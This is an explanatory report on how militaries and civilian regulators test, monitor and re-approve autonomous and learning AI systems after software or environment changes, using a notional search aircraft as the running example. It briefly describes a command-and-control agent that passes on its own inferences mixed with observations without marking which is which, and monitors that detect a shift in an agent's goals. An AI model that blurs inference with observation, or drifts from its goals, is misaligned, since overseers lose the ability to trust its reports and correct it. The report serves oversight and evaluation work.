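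The directive also requires realistic developmental and operational tests, including analysis of unexpected behaviour and resistance to cyberattack. For weapons with AI, testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data. Testing continues after fielding to check that changes haven't weakened critical safety features. The directive sets no maximum failure rate, so the officials have to judge how much evidence is enough for each weapon.

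The search aircraft carries no weapon, so the directive doesn't cover it, though the Department of Defense recommends applying the same principles to all autonomous systems. It would be less clear whether the directive applied if the aircraft sent its reports directly to an automated gun, because neither machine would both select and engage the target. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating such a chain of sensors, software and weapons as a weapon system and updating the definition to match.

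On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the update is meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Freedberg (2026) describes the order as a sweeping revision of the previous administration's restrictions on military AI. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours a more modest update that would tighten the definitions and keep the basic approach.

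The Pentagon had not published a revision when Tan wrote in late July. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has published one since. The 2023 requirements are therefore the latest known, but they may be replaced.

### A smaller test office

The directive assigns the Pentagon's independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation several jobs, including deciding what additional testing a weapon needs when a software change gives it a new mode of operation.

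In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the director's office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He wrote in a memorandum that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes properly.

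The army, navy and air force have their own operational testers, so some of the office's work overlapped with theirs. But those services also want the equipment they are testing, which is why Congress put the office outside their control. The number of test plans the office still examines in detail, and how often it finds something the services missed, would be better measures of whether oversight has become worse than the number of staff alone.

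Autonomous systems make the timing difficult because they need more analysis for each flight than older equipment did, and they need that analysis again after each major software change.

### How California approves driverless cars

California's permit system for self-driving cars is a civilian comparison. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. A company that wants to deploy must describe the roads, speeds and weather in which its cars are designed to drive themselves, and certify that they can't drive themselves in any other conditions.

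The state can also move a company back a stage. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The state suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, but let it continue testing with safety drivers. Officials said that the cars weren't safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The case shows that a staged licence can be useful when something goes wrong, and that a regulator depends heavily on honest information from the company.

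Military officials can copy the stages and the declared limits, but the rest is harder to transfer. A crash on a city street has witnesses and usually leaves a record, while a false report over a battlefield may have neither. In war, the system also faces an enemy actively working against it, as Richard and colleagues point out.

### Speed against evidence

The case for fielding systems quickly is strongest for defence against drones. In October 2026 Hegseth issued a directive to speed up the purchase and use of weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the task force in charge would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The Pentagon released a corrected version a month later (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently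 unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

There are good reasons to field a weapon quickly. If the enemy changes its drones every few months, a weapon tested for two years will meet drones its testers never saw. People who die because a defence arrived late don't appear in any test report, so a cautious official may overlook them. Real use also produces evidence about weather, tactics and tired crews that a test range can't supply.

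The reasons for waiting are just as serious. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Gallego worries about friendly fire and civilian harm. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a new directive compressed testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. The Patriot shootdowns show that a respected system can have a fault too rare for its tests to reveal. Once a unit has reorganised itself around a machine, it also can't easily give the machine up.

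Real use produces evidence only if somebody checks the results. If soldiers never visit the places where the aircraft reported lorries, after a year the army will know how many reports the aircraft sent, but not how many were false. An official who promises to learn from early fielding should therefore say who will collect the data and what result would make the army withdraw the system.

More testing is worthwhile only if it could change the decision. The search aircraft probably makes between one false report every 36 hours and one every 12 hours. If the commander would accept one every 10 hours, more flights are unlikely to change the decision and would only delay it. If the limit is one every 15 hours, the present evidence is not enough to decide. About 700 more hours of flying could be enough if the rate stayed at one every 20 hours, and would take five weeks at 20 hours a day.

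During those weeks the unit can still use the aircraft with a supervisor approving its reports, so it loses some speed but not the whole benefit. A crew facing a swarm of drones may not have that option, because nobody has time to approve each shot. The army could instead limit where and when the weapon fires by itself, for example to a zone that friendly aircraft have orders to avoid, and widen those limits as the evidence improves.

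## Keeping the evidence valid after the system changes

The army lets the search aircraft report lorries without approval on the basis of 300 hours of flights with one version of the software. Within two weeks the engineers may have loaded another version, and within a month the enemy may have bought new camouflage nets. The test report will still be accurate about those flights, but it may no longer describe the aircraft the army is using or the conditions it faces.

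### Four kinds of change

A software update invalidates some test results but not others. If the engineers change only how the supervisor's screen displays reports, the false-report rate measured in the 300 hours of flights is still valid, but earlier trials of how well supervisors check reports may not be. If they retrain the detector, the flights are only weak evidence of the new rate. Tests of a separate monitor that keeps the aircraft inside its area remain valid if the monitor doesn't use the detector.

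When a system learns during use, every flight can change it slightly in ways nobody has checked. Earlier test results remain valid only for the parts that learning can't alter, such as that monitor.

An AI agent's memory can change its behaviour while the version number stays the same, so nothing prompts a retest. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* describes an agent that maintains a picture of activity at sea from one watch to the next. The agent passes on its own inferences along with its observations, and the officer taking over can't tell which are which. Test runs that started with an empty memory are still good evidence about a newly started agent, but weaker evidence about one that has been working for a month.

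The environment or the mission can also change while the system stays the same. The Department of Defense gives the example of a surveillance aircraft that relies on satellite navigation, designed for a minor conflict and then needed in a major one where the signal is unavailable. Some of the earlier test results, such as those for fuel consumption and turning radius, still apply in the new conditions, but those for navigation don't.

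Crews have often found new uses for old equipment. Aircrews worked out how to use the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed to hit buildings, against moving vehicles. When a system has no crew, testers have to show that a new use works.

### Learning to avoid brown ground

The Department of Defense's driverless vehicle learned to avoid brown surfaces after getting stuck on fallen branches. It may now take a long detour around a safe dirt track, or fail to reach its destination if the only road there is brown. Testers have to decide whether the change was a sensible response to the branches and find out how the vehicle behaves on other brown ground.

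Testers also have to keep the test from changing the vehicle. Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs pointed out in *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)* (2019) that a learning system may give a different result each time because it has learned from the earlier trials. Ten runs over the same branches then no longer repeat the same test, because the vehicle has changed between runs. Testers can avoid this by restoring a saved copy of the software before every run. To test the learning itself, they can take twenty identical copies, give each a different month of simulated driving, and then give them all the same test. If eighteen improve and two start refusing to drive on dirt roads, the army has some evidence of the risk of letting the vehicles learn.

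Freezing the software avoids these problems, but an enemy can study a system that always behaves the same way. For that reason, the Department of Defense sees trustworthy learning as a possible advantage.

Learning can also destroy an older skill, which is called catastrophic forgetting. When a network trains on new examples, it changes the same internal settings that store what it learned before. Training does not protect the old skill if none of the new examples require it.

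Average performance can hide the loss. Suppose 98% of the vehicles the search aircraft passes are in the open and 2% are under nets, and its detector learns for a month over busy roads.

| | Before | After a month |
|---|---|---|
| Finds vehicles in the open | 90% | 93% |
| Finds vehicles under nets | 80% | 20% |
| Finds vehicles overall | 89.8% | 91.5% |

The overall figure has risen, but the detector now finds only a quarter as many of the vehicles that the enemy most wants to hide. A random check of 200 vehicles would include only about four under nets, so testers need to test detection of netted vehicles separately. In a test with 40 netted lorries, for example, the old detector would find about 32 and the new one about eight.

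### Making retesting affordable

Repeating the 300 hours of flights would take 15 days at 20 hours a day. If the engineers updated the software every two weeks, each version would be out of date before its test ended.

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to see whether anything that used to work has stopped working. The easiest way is to keep a fixed set of pictures and simulated flights and run every new version on it overnight. Testers can then compare the old and new versions case by case. Suppose the old detector is right on 1,800 of 2,000 stored pictures and the new one on 1,810. The new version may have corrected 60 mistakes and made 50 new ones. If 35 of the new mistakes are on lorries under nets, the engineers should keep the old version, even though the new one is right more often.

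A fixed test set loses its value if the engineers tune the detector until it passes. Testers can keep part of the set secret and regularly add new pictures. They can run the old version of the detector on the new pictures too, so that the comparison stays fair.

The team can save more time by choosing tests according to what changed. The Department of Defense recommends code isolation, in which developers keep safety-critical software separate from the rest. The team can then test changes to the critical part thoroughly and other changes more briefly. The separation stops a fault in one program from corrupting another, but one part can still influence another through the information it sends. If a retrained detector reports twice as many possible lorries, an unchanged planner will make the aircraft circle for longer, and the aircraft may run short of fuel. The Department of Defense also warns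 that modular designs can obscure such dependencies. The team therefore needs to fly the whole aircraft a few times even after changing a single part.

Field data can supply new tests. Figueiredo and colleagues proposed saving the data from live trials and reusing them as engineers find and fix faults. The team can run a new detector on the search aircraft's stored pictures, but a recording is not enough to test a new planner, which might have flown a different route. For that, the team can rebuild the flight in a simulator, with the recorded wind, haze and vehicle positions, and let the new planner choose its own route. This tests situations that really occurred, but only those the old version reached. The reconstruction will also lack any lorries the old version missed, unless somebody found them later.

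Stored memory needs a different comparison. Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen twin of an agent, with the software and starting memory that officials approved, and periodically giving it a sample of the live agent's inputs. If the two begin to disagree, the live agent's accumulated memory is a likely cause. The disagreement may be harmless. For example, the live agent may have learned where the friendly units are. Somebody still has to judge which answer was better.

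### Detecting a rise in false reports

Tests before release can't reveal a change that happens afterwards, so the army also needs to monitor the aircraft in service. Unlike the runtime monitors, which intervene within seconds, this slower monitoring is meant to detect a gradual change in how often something goes wrong.

In testing, the search aircraft made one false report every 20 hours. The army wants to know if the rate doubles to one every ten. A single bad day is weak evidence, because even at the old rate about one 20-hour period in twelve will contain three or more false reports. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small signs of trouble over time. After each 20 hours of flying, the team updates a score:

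Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of false reports in the latest period, Sₜ₋₁ is the previous score, and k is an allowance between the acceptable count and the unacceptable one. For random counts like these, the best allowance is (2 − 1) ÷ ln(2 ÷ 1), or about 1.44, which the team rounds to 1.5. The score rises after a period with two or more false reports and falls after a period with one or none. It can't go below zero, so a long run of good periods doesn't hide a later problem. The team raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, h.

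| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reports | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

The alarm comes after the eighth period with a threshold of 3 and after the tenth with a threshold of 4. A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. If false reports occur independently and the aircraft flies 240 hours a month, the averages are as follows.

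| Threshold | Time between false alarms at the old rate | Delay in detecting a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,060 hours (4 months) | 113 hours (2 weeks) |
| 4 | 2,440 hours (10 months) | 150 hours (19 days) |
| 5 | 5,500 hours (23 months) | 190 hours (24 days) |

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If the supervisor only has to approve reports again for a few days, the army can accept one unnecessary alarm every four months. If an alarm grounds the whole fleet, a threshold of 5 is more sensible.

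The counts depend on how thoroughly soldiers check the reported positions on the ground. If they visit only a random half, the team needs 40 hours of flying to collect the same information, and the delays double. A change in how carefully the soldiers look could also cause an alarm or hide a real deterioration. A score based on false reports doesn't measure how many lorries the detector misses. A detector that no longer recognises lorries under nets might send fewer false reports, so the army should also hide some of its own lorries in the search area and count how many the aircraft finds.

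The team should keep comparing the aircraft's rate with the approved rate. Some monitoring programs update their baseline as data arrive, and Richard and colleagues warn that this can hide a slow decline.

### How organisations monitor systems in service

Published accounts from 2025 and 2026 suggest that monitoring is still much weaker than testing before release. Richard and colleagues found that current practice is better at monitoring data than an agent's actions. Monitoring in healthcare, finance and industry mostly looks for unusual inputs, changes in a model's confidence, or delayed falls in performance. Reviews they cite also found little standardisation in real deployments. *From Bench to Bedside*, an article on governing AI in health care, cites a 2025 draft from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that discusses plans for detecting changes in data after a product goes on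 sale.

By watching inputs, the search aircraft's team would notice the first snow of winter, but not that an agent had begun to act on an old inference in its memory, because the incoming data could look normal. Researchers are therefore developing monitors that track an agent's behaviour, such as which tools it uses and in what order. In one 2025 experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, monitors with adaptive thresholds detected four kinds of unusual behaviour, including a shift in the agent's goals, faster than monitors with fixed thresholds did.

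These methods can show that behaviour has changed, but according to Richard and colleagues, it is still unsettled how large a change should lead to a retest, a return to an earlier version or withdrawal. The army can calculate a threshold for the search aircraft because it knows the measured false-report rate and roughly what a false report costs. Few agents that plan or coordinate have such a clear baseline.

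### When evidence expires

An official who approves a system can decide in advance what will end the approval. Richard and colleagues recommend expiry conditions with a named owner, and suggest that a change in the system's behaviour should be able to reopen an approval, as in aviation and nuclear power. The rules for the search aircraft might look like this.

| What happens | Evidence that expires | What the aircraft may do until the army replaces it |
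|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the detector | False-report and detection rates | Search, with a supervisor approving each report |
| The false-report score reaches its threshold | False-report rate | The same |
| The enemy adopts a new net | Detection rate for hidden lorries | Report lorries, but commanders can't treat a searched area as empty |
| Engineers change the flight controls | Tests of how the aircraft obeys its boundary | Fly only over the test range |
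| Six months pass without a ground check | False-report rate | Search, with a supervisor approving each report |

Each test result needs its own expiry date. A detection rate measured a year ago is nearly useless if the enemy changes its camouflage every three months, but a turning radius measured at the same time may still be accurate. A single expiry date for the whole approval would make the army repeat some tests too often and others too rarely.

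Returning the aircraft to a lower level of authority is usually better than grounding it, because the supervisor's checks provide data for deciding whether to restore permission. But this works only if the army has not reassigned too many of its trained supervisors by the time the alarm sounds.

### Changes approved in advance

If every update needed a full new approval, manufacturers would have good reason to leave faults unfixed. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a 2026 article on European rules, reports that documentation and cost often lead companies to sell medical AI that doesn't change after release.

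The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, described in its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A manufacturer applying to sell an AI-enabled device describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effects. If the FDA approves this plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new application for each one.

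Under the December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance, the methods should cover how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and deliver the update. The manufacturer sets the pass marks beforehand and keeps test data separate from training data. If a new version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and must not release the change.

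The manufacturer should also compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The comparison with the original prevents a slow decline. If each version were compared only with the previous one and allowed to be one point worse, ten updates could lose ten points without any of them failing.

An approved plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning", according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. A manufacturer that departs from its plan will probably need a new application, and under the 2024 text, penalties can include seizure of the product. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the current guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application. The FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves,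 but suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on the automatic changes.

One manufacturer has used a plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out. The developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used for training, and checked that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. The group comparison is valuable because it would show whether the new version had lost an ability the previous one had. A single update shows that the procedure can work, but not how often it would catch a bad update.

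The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial change requires a new assessment unless the provider defined the change in the first assessment. It adds that the law doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

An army could likewise approve in advance any retraining of the search aircraft's detector that uses the same camera and the same types of vehicle, as long as the new version passes the regression set and 40 searches for netted lorries. A new camera, or a detector that also looks for people, would need a new approval. The main weakness of such plans is that they cover only foreseen changes. This is a greater problem in war than in medicine, because an enemy tries to create situations that nobody planned for. The army can partly solve it by approving a type of change, such as retraining on new camouflage,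 before it knows what the camouflage will look like.

### Continuous evaluation as an excuse

The Department of Defense wants testing to continue after units accept a system because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare. It recommends continuous monitoring, regular trials in realistic scenarios, and teams that try to make the fielded system fail. These reasons for continued testing are sound, but a programme that is behind schedule can also use them to postpone tests it could have run before fielding.

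Miller (2025), in *Then What?*, favours repeated assessment over one late formal test, but cautions that improving equipment in the field works only if its users can use it at all. He describes an experimental rifle scope for US Marines that solved specific operational problems, but having to carry spare batteries just to use a rifle ruled it out for individual riflemen. An early trial with a few riflemen could find such a problem, which no later software update would fix.

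Monitoring also can't replace prior evidence about severe failures, because it detects a problem only after failures have happened. With a threshold of 4, the search aircraft would send about 15 false reports, on average, before the army detected a doubled rate. The army could tolerate 15 wasted patrols, but it could not justify 15 attacks on friendly vehicles. A weapon therefore needs strong evidence and enforced limits before its first use.

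The promised evaluation may also never happen. The Department of Defense acknowledges that testing after acceptance needs continuing staff and funding, that it can disrupt operations, and that current policy doesn't always support continuous testing. Once a system is in service, its monitoring is easy to cut because the aircraft flies just as well without it. The army should therefore have the monitoring running before it grants the new authority. For example, it should assign patrols to check the search aircraft's reports before the aircraft is allowed to send any without approval.
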